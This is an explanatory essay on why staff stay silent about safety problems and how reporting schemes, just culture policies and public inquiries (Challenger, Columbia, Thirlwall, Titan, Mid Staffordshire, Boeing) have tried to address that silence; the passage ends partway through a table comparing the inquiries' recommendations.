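Suppose a nurse who is alone when she notices a faulty pump has a 60 percent chance of reporting it. If five nurses notice it and each still has a 60 percent chance, the chance that at least one reports it is about 99 percent. But if each assumes that another will report it, and the individual chance drops to 15 percent, the chance of any report is 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent. With these invented numbers, the hospital is slightly less likely to hear about the pump when five nurses have seen it than when one has.

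People may also think their bosses already know. In Milliken and colleagues' study, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet suggested that co-workers knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. If a whole department talks about a problem at lunch, people can easily forget that nobody has told the manager.

### Getting used to abnormal results

A warning sign can appear so often that people stop seeing it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. On a cold morning, rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

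Engineers first found that hot gas was damaging the seals in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design did not allow for any such damage. They investigated, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and continued flying. When later flights came back with damaged seals, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. They could then accept somewhat worse damage by extending the same reasoning slightly. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

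A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance that the first 24 would all go well (0.96^24).

Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Engineers and managers had recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews, but they had gradually changed their minds about what was alarming. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did argue against launching in the cold. They had too little data to prove that the seals would fail, and after NASA managers challenged them, their own managers overruled them. The belief that people need solid data before raising a concern can do harm even when they do raise one,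 if their listeners share that belief.

Organisations often accept odd results without any harm, and we hear about the cases where they were wrong to. They also couldn't stop work for every anomaly. But something similar may happen on hospital wards. Smit and Peddle report that some nurses see near misses as a routine part of the job. A nurse who catches a wrong dose every week could come to think the checks are working well, instead of asking why the wrong dose keeps arriving.

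### Weighing up whether to report

Many of these causes fit into a simple comparison. A person reports a problem if:

chance of a fix × value of the fix > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation + effort

The chances are the person's own estimates, accurate or not, and the value is how much the fix matters to that person. The chance of a fix is the extra chance that this report adds, which may be close to zero if a colleague has already reported the problem. If the report would reveal the person's own mistake, the right-hand side also includes any punishment for that mistake.

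Suppose a nurse notices that two drugs come in boxes that look alike. Getting the boxes changed is worth 100 points to her, and filling in the form takes 5 points of effort. She trusts her manager and doesn't fear retaliation. If she thinks a report has a 10 percent chance of getting the boxes changed, its expected benefit is 0.10 × 100 = 10 points. This is more than 5, so she reports. A year later, after several reports that nobody answered, she puts the chance at 3 percent. The expected benefit is now 3 points, which is less than 5, so she says nothing, even though she still doesn't fear retaliation.

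If her manager promised that nobody would be punished for reporting, it would make no difference, because she already thought the risk of punishment was zero. Answering her old reports could help if it made her think that a new one had more than a 5 percent chance of success. A form that took half the effort would also be enough, because the effort would then count for only 2.5 points. She would file a report even though she still expected little to come of it.

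Her colleague sees the same boxes and still believes in the 10 percent chance, but she also thinks there is a 2 percent chance that she will lose her job if she reports, and her job is worth 1,000 points to her. The right side is 0.02 × 1,000 + 5 = 25, against 10 on the left, so she stays silent as well. A simpler form wouldn't change her mind, because the risk to her job alone is 20 points, which outweighs the benefit even if reporting takes no effort. The two nurses look the same from the outside because neither has filed a report. An engineer at an AI developer could make the same comparison, though the risks and rewards might be very different.

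The comparison applies only once someone has recognised a problem, so it can't explain why people overlook problems or get used to them. It also assumes people are calmer than they often are. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people remember bad outcomes more easily and may therefore overestimate the danger. Someone who keeps quiet out of habit, because speaking up seems out of place, may never make the comparison.

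The formula also leaves out moral duty. Some people report because they think it is right, even if they expect it to harm them and achieve little. Archer and colleagues found eight mentions of a strong sense of duty making people more likely to report, and five of a sense of responsibility. We could add points to the left-hand side for a clear conscience, but if we can choose how many, we can make the formula fit any decision after the fact, and it predicts nothing. People who feel a duty to speak up don't always do so. One man in Milliken and colleagues' study felt a "moral imperative" to object to the treatment of a colleague, but he feared losing his job and did nothing.

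### Is fear the main barrier?

Fear ranks first in Archer and colleagues' review partly because they put nearly all kinds of fear in one category but split problems of effort between two. The time a report takes (29 mentions), complexity (28), workload (50) and access to the system (27) add up to 134. Mentions of futility are also spread across categories. Negative attitudes to reporting, which typically came from a belief that it doesn't lead to improvement, had 53 mentions. Missing feedback, a lack of learning, poor use of data and poor responses from managers had another 45, for a total of 98. Fear is still the largest group at 161, or 196 if we include the lack of anonymity and damage to working relationships, but effort and futility together come to 232.

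Oweidat and colleagues asked the same nurses about all three. Of the 308, 183 (59 percent) agreed that they worried about disciplinary action, 158 (51 percent) that they forgot to report when the ward was busy, and 151 (49 percent) that reporting was unlikely to improve the system. (These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, because some of its printed percentages don't match them.) Fear again ranks first, but not by much. Between 43 and 59 percent of nurses agreed with each of the 19 barriers on the questionnaire. They may have faced nearly all of these barriers to a similar degree, or some of them may have tended to agree with any statement they were given.

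The aircrew study more strongly supports fear as an explanation. Weighted by group size, about 55 percent of crew members gave fear of punishment as a reason for silence, and 35 percent gave futility. But flight attendants made up almost half the sample and were by far the most afraid of punishment. First officers mentioned futility more often than punishment, and captains mentioned neither. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, only one more person mentioned futility than retaliation, a difference too small to mean anything.

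Evidence from the NHS points more to effort and futility. In a survey of 581 clinicians that Louch and colleagues reviewed, the barriers to completing a report included lack of time, lack of feedback and the expectation that nobody would act. Many clinicians also thought fear of repercussions contributed to poor reporting. Staff at three NHS ambulance services said fear of blame had once been widespread but had since declined. The main barrier may therefore change over time. If an organisation makes reporting less frightening, its staff might still not report because they are busy or expect nothing to happen.

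Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining their own silence, and they may not know their real reasons or want to admit them. Someone who is afraid of a colleague may blame a lack of time instead, and someone who didn't bother to report may blame a punitive manager. Ceken and Unsal, in *Cabin crew members' silence*, identified "laziness" as a theme in interviews with 21 flight attendants, alongside fear of punishment, futility and workload.

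Fear is probably a major cause of silence, especially if it includes the fear of upsetting colleagues, but the evidence does not show that it causes more silence than the effort of reporting or the belief that reporting is futile. A hospital could learn what keeps its own staff silent by shortening the form on some wards, chosen at random, and guaranteeing a personal reply to every report on others. If reports rose only on the wards with the guaranteed reply, the earlier silence would more likely have come from a sense of futility than from the length of the form.

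## Which errors should be punished, and who decides?

In 2006 a nurse in Wisconsin gave a 16-year-old girl in labour a bag of epidural painkiller instead of penicillin, and the girl died. The nurse lost her job, and prosecutors charged her with criminal neglect, which carried up to six years in jail. A nurse who read about the case, and later picked up the wrong bag but put it back in time, would have a strong reason to tell nobody. Yet many people would still want some penalty for a mistake that killed a child.

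In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) recounts this case and argues that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors, but not from making them. He cites a 50 percent fall in incident reports after Dutch air traffic controllers were taken to court over a near miss. In New Zealand, investigators of a fatal crash in 1995 gave the cockpit voice recording to prosecutors, and pilots there soon began disabling their own recorders. These are single cases, and the Dutch reports may have fallen partly for other reasons, but both responses are what one would expect from people who fear prosecution.

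Others think fear is useful. In 1996, mechanics loaded oxygen generators without safety caps into the hold of a ValuJet airliner. The plane caught fire and crashed, killing 110 people. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported the prosecutions that followed and wrote that people needed "some fear" that doing a job badly could land them in court.

Both sides could be right. Suppose staff at a hospital make 100 errors a year and report 40. When the hospital begins to punish errors, staff take more care and make only 95, but they report only 19. The hospital has prevented 5 errors and lost 21 reports. In this example, punishment reduces errors overall only if the lost reports would have prevented fewer than 5 errors.

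### Error, risky behaviour and recklessness

Just culture is an attempt to punish only where punishment could do some good. Punishment can discourage people from taking risks, but it can't prevent lapses of memory, because people don't choose to have them.

James Reason's version is a decision tree for managers to work through after an incident. They ask whether the person intended the act and its consequences, whether they knowingly broke a safe procedure, and whether their training was inadequate. Vietnam Airlines uses a variant in which managers also consider whether the system encouraged people to break the rule, or whether breaking it had become normal local practice. A history of unsafe acts may show that someone needs training or counselling, but doesn't prove that they are to blame.

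David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, helped to spread the idea in American hospitals. In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), he distinguishes four kinds of behaviour. Human error is inadvertently doing something other than what one should. Negligence is failing to recognise a risk one should have recognised, and recklessness is consciously disregarding a serious risk. An intentional rule violation is knowingly breaking a rule, which isn't always dangerous.

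In one of Marx's examples, a laboratory technologist goes to the refrigerator for blood that a patient has stored for their own use. A colleague interrupts her with a question, and she comes back with blood from other donors. Marx counts this as human error, and as negligence because everyone expects a technologist to fetch the right blood. A hospital that punished all negligence would punish ordinary forgetfulness, which is a good reason to draw the line at recklessness instead.

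Marx later reduced his categories to three, as he explains in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007). A driver who drifts over the speed limit without noticing has made an error, and the best response to errors is usually to make the system safer. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is acceptable, as when a nurse who knows a patient skips the identity check. This calls for coaching. A drunk driver is reckless, and Marx would punish recklessness whether or not it hurts anyone.

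Ignoring the outcome can be difficult. In another of Marx's examples, a technologist doesn't want to speak to her supervisor, so she forges a colleague's initials to make it look as if two people have checked a unit of blood. The blood is the right unit, and the patient is fine. Marx still considers her conduct the worst in his paper, worse than that of a colleague whose mistake made a patient ill.

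### The substitution test

That colleague was a new phlebotomist, someone who takes blood samples. Early one morning she drew blood from a patient who was annoyed by the bright lights. She knew she had to label the tubes at the bedside, but she had already checked the patient's identity, so she turned off the lights and took the tubes to the nurses' station to label them. A nurse put down an unlabelled tube nearby. The phlebotomist mistook it for one of hers and put her patient's name on it. The laboratory matched blood to the wrong sample, and the patient had a moderately severe reaction to the transfusion.

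In the substitution test, the peers of a worker who made an error consider whether someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the worker is probably blameless.

The answer depends on which act they consider. Almost anyone might pick up a stray tube that looked like their own. But she chose to leave the bedside with unlabelled tubes, so the hospital would need to know how common that is. Suppose it asks ten phlebotomists, and eight admit doing the same when a patient is upset. It would then be punishing her for bad luck, and would do better to change the routine. Marx suggests printing labels automatically at the bedside.

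If all ten say they would never do it, her manager should look at her training, since she was new. Under the Vietnam Airlines guide, the manager would consider negligence only if the training and other conditions were adequate. Even then, Marx would not call her reckless, because she did not see labelling at the nurses' station as a serious risk. Her shortcut looks like at-risk behaviour in his later scheme, so a supervisor should coach her.

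The ten phlebotomists will tell the truth only if they aren't afraid to. The test also excuses any unsafe habit that is common enough, because it only checks whether someone behaved normally. Marx estimates that doctors on their rounds clean their hands properly only about half the time, so most doctors who failed to do so would pass.

Marx also wonders what the phlebotomist would have told investigators if she had expected discipline for breaking the rule. She might have claimed that she followed the procedure and didn't know how the tube got the wrong label, and the hospital would have learned nothing about the nurses' station.

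### Reporting to NASA

American aviation deals with this problem by sending reports to NASA, which cannot punish anyone. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, a pilots' association, it did so after a 1974 airline crash revealed how little information different groups in aviation were sharing. The FAA soon decided that people would report more freely to someone else, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

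The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that anyone, including pilots, mechanics and flight attendants, can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA staff can use to ask questions. They then stamp the strip with the time and return it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they pass it to the FAA after removing these details. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

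There are two exceptions, where NASA passes on reports without removing the names. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

The FAA may not use any other ASRS report to take action against someone. It can still act if it learns of a violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller who saw an aircraft in the wrong place. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

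- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who misreads a chart, strays into restricted airspace and reports it eight days later would probably keep their licence. Reporting would not protect them if they had entered the airspace on purpose, or if their mistake had ended in an accident.

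AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. Talbot Martin, a lawyer who advises its members, recommends reporting even an event from more than 10 days ago if the pilot has only just learned of a possible problem. Self-interest encourages reporting, but it may also affect which problems pilots report to NASA. They have more to gain from reporting a broken rule than from reporting a confusing runway sign that hasn't yet misled them.

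### A duty to report in Europe

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and some other staff to report certain events that could seriously endanger safety. It also requires employers and governments to run voluntary reporting systems for everything else.

| | American ASRS | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
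| Who receives the report | NASA | Usually the employer, which passes it to a national or EU authority |
| Time limit | 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | 72 hours for mandatory reports |
| Protection from the employer | Not part of the FAA's waiver | The employer may not penalise staff because of a report |
| Accidents | No protection from penalties | Protected, subject to the exceptions below |
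| Exceptions | Crimes, deliberate violations and incompetence, among others | Wilful misconduct, and severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility |

The EU protects both the person who writes a report and the people named in it. But someone who had a duty to report an event and deliberately didn't can lose that protection and face a penalty. Employers must consult staff representatives before writing their own just culture rules, and staff can complain to a national body if their employer breaks those rules.

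The protection has gaps. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learn about only from a report, but national criminal law takes precedence, so a controller may be better protected in one country than in another. Injured people can also still sue. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it found that people were submitting more reports, and more complete ones, but that there had been difficulties applying the just culture rules. The UK has kept a version of these protections since leaving the EU, set out in *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, and its aviation regulator is responsible for enforcing them.

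### Who draws the line?

Dekker thinks most just culture policies concentrate on the wrong question. They tell managers to draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, as if a careful investigator could find blame in the act itself. But at every step in Reason's tree, someone has to make a judgement, such as what counts as adequate training or how much care a "reasonable" person would have taken. An earlier EU directive protected people who reported incidents, except in cases of gross negligence, and each state's courts decided what gross negligence was.

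Dekker shows how much depends on the choice of description by discussing a British surgeon in New Zealand who was charged with manslaughter after three of his patients died. A court might see a crime, but others could see a failure to check the skills of surgeons arriving from abroad, or a hospital that gave a surgeon medical students instead of junior doctors to assist him. Each description leads to a different remedy, and punishing the surgeon wouldn't give the next one better assistants.

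The people who choose the description usually have interests of their own. A manager who cut staffing might prefer to blame a careless nurse. Marx himself found that hospital staff judged doctors and nurses very differently for the same failure to clean their hands. *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, from the British health managers' union MiP, reports that ethnic minority staff at many NHS trusts face a disproportionate number of disciplinary cases. In the worst cases, managers have used disciplinary action to suppress concerns about patient care.

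Dekker considers several ways to share this power. A special judge could review a prosecutor's case before it goes ahead. Some countries place the prosecutor within the aviation regulator, which gives the prosecutor access to expertise, but the regulator may want to hide its own part in an incident. Professional boards understand the work, but they may sacrifice an individual to protect the profession's reputation. Inside an organisation, Dekker would have a separate safety department handle incidents instead of the direct manager of the person involved, and would include colleagues who do the same job.

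He is right that blame requires judgement, but some judgements are much easier than others. The forged initials would be hard to justify under any description. Clear rules also limit managers, who have less room to punish someone they dislike if they must apply a written test and explain the result. Who decides matters most in cases like the phlebotomist's, where reasonable people could disagree.

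### Asking who was hurt

Dekker's alternative is restorative just culture. After an incident, the people involved meet and discuss who was hurt, what those people need, and whose job it is to provide it. The meeting may include the patient, the family and the staff member who made the mistake. The nurse might explain what happened and apologise, and the hospital might support her and change how it stores the drug. Dekker argues that this still holds people accountable, because they have to give an account of what they did and help prevent it happening again.

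Mersey Care, a mental health and community trust in the Liverpool area, introduced this approach in 2016. It replaced many investigations with conversations among those affected and stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. It also removed judgemental language from its policies and appointed staff to promote the approach.

Kaur, de Boer and colleagues (2019), in *Restorative Just Culture*, evaluated the change by comparing the trust's records from before and after it, interviewing staff and spending nine days on site. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two of the trust's operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by between 7 and 18 percent a year from 2014 to 2017, and requests for face-to-face counselling rose from 283 to 378 a year. Kaur and colleagues estimated the financial benefit at about £2.5 million. In its own account, published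 by NHS England (2019), the trust reports that disciplinary investigations fell 54 percent over two years while its workforce more than doubled.

These results don't show that the new approach made staff more willing to report. Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group, and they measured the rise in reports from 2014, two years before the change. They also assumed that the number of incidents had stayed about the same. The fall in suspensions is also weak evidence of a better culture. The trust had decided to suspend fewer people, so the fall shows that managers carried out the policy.

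The financial estimate is even weaker. Kaur and colleagues assumed that the new approach had caused half of the savings they found. Most of the savings were in salaries, which fell from £157 million to £143 million in the first year, after correction for inflation and acquisitions, but rose to £154 million in the next.

The evaluators mostly interviewed managers, and two of the evaluators were managers themselves. *Transforming organisational culture principles and practice of restorative just culture* lists Rafferty as the trust's chief executive and Oates as its director of workforce. Dekker was another co-author. This does not mean the programme failed, and fewer needless suspensions would be worthwhile even if reporting did not change. But the evaluation did not measure whether patients were safer or whether injured patients and their families thought the process was fair.

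### Can protection shield the negligent?

A bereaved family may see all this as a way for professionals to excuse each other. Dekker concedes that rules protecting reports can make it harder for patients and relatives to find out what happened, even if they don't want revenge. Some regulators have had doubts too. In the late 1970s the FAA believed that the immunity ASRS then offered was preventing it from enforcing its rules properly. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed a change but modified it after a hostile reaction.

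Defenders of these schemes reply, mostly correctly, that immunity covers the act of reporting, not every act that someone reports. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule cannot avoid a penalty by telling NASA about it, and the FAA can investigate using other evidence. But ASRS also protects pilots from penalties for inadvertent violations, some of which are careless. In Europe, a careless mistake may go unpunished because the only evidence of it is a report.

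Without protection, though, the authorities would often have no report, and so nothing to punish. This argument is strong for a near miss that only one person noticed, but much weaker when a patient has died and everyone on the ward knows. In that case there will probably be an investigation even if nobody files a report, which may be why the American scheme excludes accidents.

A hospital can also tell a family how their relative died without handing over the confidential report a nurse made to help the hospital learn from what happened. Marx describes a public scheme in New Zealand that compensates people injured by medical errors, so they don't have to sue their doctor or prove that an honest mistake was blameworthy. They can still go to the regulator if they think the doctor was reckless.

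### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

In an open system, the people who handle a report know who wrote it, and they often include the writer's manager. An investigator can interview the reporter, examine the equipment with them and go back with more questions. But because they can be identified, some people don't report at all and others leave things out, like the British maternity staff who did not mention bullying.

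In a confidential system, a few people know the reporter's name and keep it from everyone else. They can ask the reporter questions and explain what they did about the report. But an investigator may have to avoid asking an obvious question on the ward if it would reveal who made the report.

An investigator cannot ask whoever wrote an anonymous report for more details. If the report mentions a faulty pump but doesn't say which one, the investigator may have to check every pump in the building. The investigator may also be unable to tell whether two reports describe the same event, or whether one was malicious, and cannot thank the reporter or tell them what changed. The reporter may also miss out on protection, which is hard to claim without proof of having written the report.

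An ASRS report is confidential while NASA has the identification strip and effectively anonymous once NASA has returned it. The reporter keeps the strip as proof of filing, but an analyst who later thinks of a new question can't contact them.

Removing a name often isn't enough to hide someone's identity. The EU regulation distinguishes "disidentified" reports, which leave out personal data such as names and addresses, from anonymised ones, which also leave out any detail that could reveal who was involved, including the organisation's name. A disidentified report might still mention the only evening flight from a small airport, and colleagues at the airline would know who the captain was. Taking out the airport and the time would protect the captain, but if the cause was the lighting on that runway at dusk, the report would no longer help anyone find it. The same problem could arise at an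 AI developer where perhaps three people have seen a particular test result, because a report that describes the result in enough detail to be useful may make its author easy to identify.

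## What have public inquiries found and recommended?

After a disaster, a government may appoint a judge or a panel of experts to find out how it happened. These investigators can often require people to give evidence and hand over their emails, which lets them trace a warning from the person who gave it to the person who set it aside. In most of the cases below, somebody spoke up, but the warning failed at a later step.

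### When managers ask for proof

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that staff then asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take.

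The head of the group that studied launch films made the first request for the pictures, to a shuttle manager. A manager at a NASA contractor made the second. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, made the third in an email to his engineering manager. Linda Ham, who chaired the group of managers running the mission, tried to find out who needed the pictures but did not ask the damage team. When she found no formal requirement for them, she ended the request.

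Managers expected Rocha's team to show that the pictures were "mandatory", but the team needed the pictures to find out whether there was any serious damage. The board observed that NASA normally made engineers prove that a flight was safe, but that these engineers had to prove it was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. He told the board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. His reason matches one of the five beliefs about speaking up that Detert and Edmondson described.

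Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The managers had some reason to be confident, because foam had come off the tank on most flights, at least six times from the same place, and every one of those shuttles had returned safely. Diane Vaughan, who had studied the Challenger disaster, contributed to the board's work, and the board recognised the pattern she called the normalisation of deviance. It concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam."

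The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical requirements, approve any exceptions and decide what counts as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and the group would have no responsibility for the schedule or the budget. The board also wanted NASA to arrange routine pictures of every shuttle in orbit. This simpler measure might have helped Rocha more, because he wouldn't have had to ask anyone for pictures.

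Managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England also wanted proof. Courts have convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse in its unit for newborn babies, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others in 2015 and 2016. Kathryn Thirlwall, a senior appeal judge, led a public inquiry into how the hospital and the wider NHS had responded, and published her report on 15 September 2026. She assumed that Letby was guilty, which some medical experts dispute.

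The Journal's *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* summarises Thirlwall's account of who knew what. In August 2015, a test result pointed to insulin poisoning in one baby. A clinician dismissed the idea that it was deliberate, and nobody told senior managers. Suspicions became clearer when another baby died that October, and Thirlwall believes the hospital should have taken Letby off the unit then. In May 2016, senior managers attended a meeting about the high death rate and the frequent presence of one nurse. Letby stayed on the unit, and two more babies died in June. The hospital moved her to office work in July but did not call the police until May 2017.

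In the meantime, it commissioned several reviews of the deaths. None of them addressed whether someone was harming babies on purpose.

Mondaq's *Learnings For Local Government From The Thirlwall Inquiry* reports that people at the hospital kept replying that there was "no evidence" against any individual. They said Letby might have worked more shifts or looked after sicker babies. Some staff felt unable to raise a concern without "actual evidence". The chief executive, who was also responsible for safeguarding (protecting patients from abuse), accepted that the hospital should have involved the police and other outside bodies instead of monitoring the unit and waiting for further incidents.

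Managers also had the hospital's reputation to protect. According to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*, the deaths did not appear on the risk register until July 2016, and whoever made the entry scored the risk to the hospital's reputation above the risk to patients. The board did not routinely receive information about babies' deaths. The consultants who had raised concerns faced recriminations, and after Letby lodged a grievance, the hospital had them sign a letter of apology to her.

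The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 45* recommends a one-page protocol for any suspicion that a health worker has deliberately harmed a patient. Managers would have to act at once on a suspicion raised in good faith, even if they didn't believe it and the person raising it wasn't sure. They could drop a concern only if it was obviously irrational or malicious, and they would have to record why they thought so.

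Managers at both NASA and Chester wanted proof before they would allow the enquiry most likely to produce it. Both sets of recommendations would make that enquiry easier to start. But a needless picture of a shuttle wing takes some money and a little of the military's time, whereas a needless murder investigation could ruin a nurse's life. Acting on weak evidence is therefore easier to justify for Columbia than for Chester, unless the hospital can act without doing much harm to an innocent person.

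### When speaking up is dangerous

In June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, chief executive of OceanGate, which built and operated the submersible. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation published its report in August 2025.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had inspected an earlier version of the vessel. In January 2018 he gave Rush and other managers a written list of problems, including the lack of proper tests for flaws in the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate dismissed him within days. Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblowers' complaints of retaliation, and OceanGate sued him. He withdrew his complaint later that year as part of a settlement, before OSHA completed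 an investigation. The Coast Guard's investigators considered this a missed chance for the government to intervene.

OceanGate replaced the hull Lochridge had inspected after finding a crack in it, so he did not predict exactly what happened five years later. But there were warning signs with the second hull too. At the end of a dive in July 2022, people heard a loud bang, and sensors afterwards showed a change in how the hull responded to pressure. OceanGate did not properly investigate and carried on diving.

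The investigators concluded that OceanGate had used dismissals, and the threat of them, to discourage staff and contractors from raising safety concerns. An employee who saw what happened to Lochridge would probably have thought speaking up was riskier than before. They could also reasonably have thought it less likely to work, since a detailed report from a senior colleague had changed so little. The investigators recommended a clearer agreement between the Coast Guard and OSHA about whistleblowers, and federal rules covering more submersibles. A law against retaliation already existed when OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, but it was too slow to help him.

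Between 2005 and 2009, some patients at Stafford Hospital in England went without food, drink or help to reach the toilet. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the Mid Staffordshire inquiry (2013), heard from Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department. She had complained that senior nurses pressed staff to falsify waiting times so that the hospital would appear to meet a national four-hour target. Colleagues threatened her, and she became afraid to walk to her car after a night shift.

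Another warning came in a consultant's report on a 20-year-old man who died of a ruptured spleen after the emergency department sent him home with what staff thought were bruised ribs. The consultant wrote the report for the inquest and concluded that better care would probably have saved the man. The hospital's legal staff asked the consultant to leave out some of the criticism, and the coroner never received the report.

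Francis found that the hospital's board had concentrated on its finances and on national targets. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37* notes that the annual reports at Chester also strongly emphasised finance. Rob Behrens, a former health ombudsman, told the inquiry that NHS organisations had put staff welfare and culture in "second or third place" behind productivity, finance and staffing.

Francis made 290 recommendations. The best known is a legal duty of candour, under which an organisation must tell patients or their families when its care may have caused death or serious harm. He also recommended banning "gagging" clauses that stop staff from disclosing risks to patient safety. Staff who reported an incident would have a right to hear what the hospital had done about it, or why it had done nothing.

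These remedies did not give nurses who were afraid to speak up anyone new to tell. The government then asked Francis to review whistleblowing across the NHS. His Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015) drew on about 19,500 survey replies and more than 600 written accounts. Over 30 percent of the hospital staff in the survey who had raised a concern said they felt unsafe afterwards. Among those who had never raised one, 18 percent gave lack of trust in the system as a reason and 15 percent gave fear of victimisation.

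People chose whether to take part, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to. Francis also did not check whether each written account was true. But the survey included people whose concerns had come to nothing and people who had never had concerns, so it gives a broader picture than a study of one disaster.

The review set out 20 principles on culture, training, investigations, the law and support for people who speak up. Its most visible proposal was a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian in every NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals or other services). Staff could take a concern to the guardian instead of their manager, and the guardian would have direct access to the chief executive and the board. A national officer would support the guardians and review cases that trusts had handled badly.

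The US Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture in 2020, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel's 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, ran surveys and interviewed over 250 people. Their 2024 report found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Many staff doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, and they were often confused about which system to use.

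Some Boeing employees approve parts of its aircraft on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect their independence. The panel found that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence these employees' pay and their chances of being sent home without pay. A company that promises not to dismiss anyone for speaking up can still punish them in many less visible ways.

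A committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) had already described one warning given before the crashes, a subject the panel did not try to trace. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to say that production was becoming unsafe and should pause. His workers were exhausted and were doing jobs out of order. Boeing did not stop the line, and the first of the two aircraft crashed that October. Investigators blamed both crashes largely on flight-control software, though Ethiopian and American investigators still disagree about whether a manufacturing fault also contributed to the second. Boeing had good reason to take Pierson's concern seriously, even though it would be too simple to say that he had foreseen the crashes.

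### When patients give the warning

In August 2025, the British government asked Valerie Amos, a member of the House of Lords, to investigate why women and babies were still suffering avoidable harm in England's maternity services. According to Geldards' *National Maternity and Neonatal Investigation report exposes widespread failures*, she examined 12 NHS trusts and heard from almost 11,000 women, relatives and bereaved parents.

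Her final report appeared on 30 June 2026. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Baroness Amos' final report sets out recommendations for reform*, the report's central finding was a failure to listen. Women at every trust said staff had dismissed them or excluded them from decisions, and had left them without answers when something went wrong. Staff had turned some women away when they came to hospital with urgent symptoms.

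The women in these cases knew something was wrong and told the right people, but they were not staff, and a hospital's incident system does not necessarily record what patients tell a midwife. A midwife who doesn't believe a patient is in danger sees no reason to file a report. Sub-postmasters who reported faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software were also disbelieved.

Penningtons Manches Cooper, a law firm that represents affected families, calls the failure to listen the root cause of repeated harm. But Amos also found chronic staff shortages and burnout, and staff told her that empathy was often the first thing to go. These causes are hard to separate. A midwife with too many patients might fail to listen because she has no time, and training her to listen would then achieve little. Amos made eight recommendations, including a Maternity and Neonatal Commissioner established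 by law, better buildings and digital systems, and work to counter racism.

Other public bodies have failed in similar ways. The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, drew together lessons from public inquiries and other independent reviews in *Recognising and Responding to Early Warning Signs in Public Sector Bodies* (2025). It found that organisations repeatedly failed to learn from similar incidents or to act on concerns from employees or the public. Boards often lacked effective oversight of problems, and organisations responsible for a major failure tended to have an overly defensive culture. The committee did not propose new penalties, but it offered leaders 20 points for reflection, which employees can also use to question their leaders.

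### Comparing the recommendations

The table gives the main examples of six kinds of measure. Some of the inquiries also made smaller recommendations on the same subjects.

| Measure | Who recommended it, and in what form |
|---|---|
| Independent channel | Freedom to Speak Up Review: a guardian in every trust and a national officer. Mondaq on Thirlwall: the health ombudsman takes over the national guardian's work, with more power to investigate complaints. |
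| Protection from retaliation | Freedom to Speak Up Review: stronger legal protection, and help for whistleblowers to find another NHS job. Boeing panel: less scope for managers to punish staff who approve aircraft for the FAA. Titan investigators: a clearer agreement between agencies about whistleblowers. |
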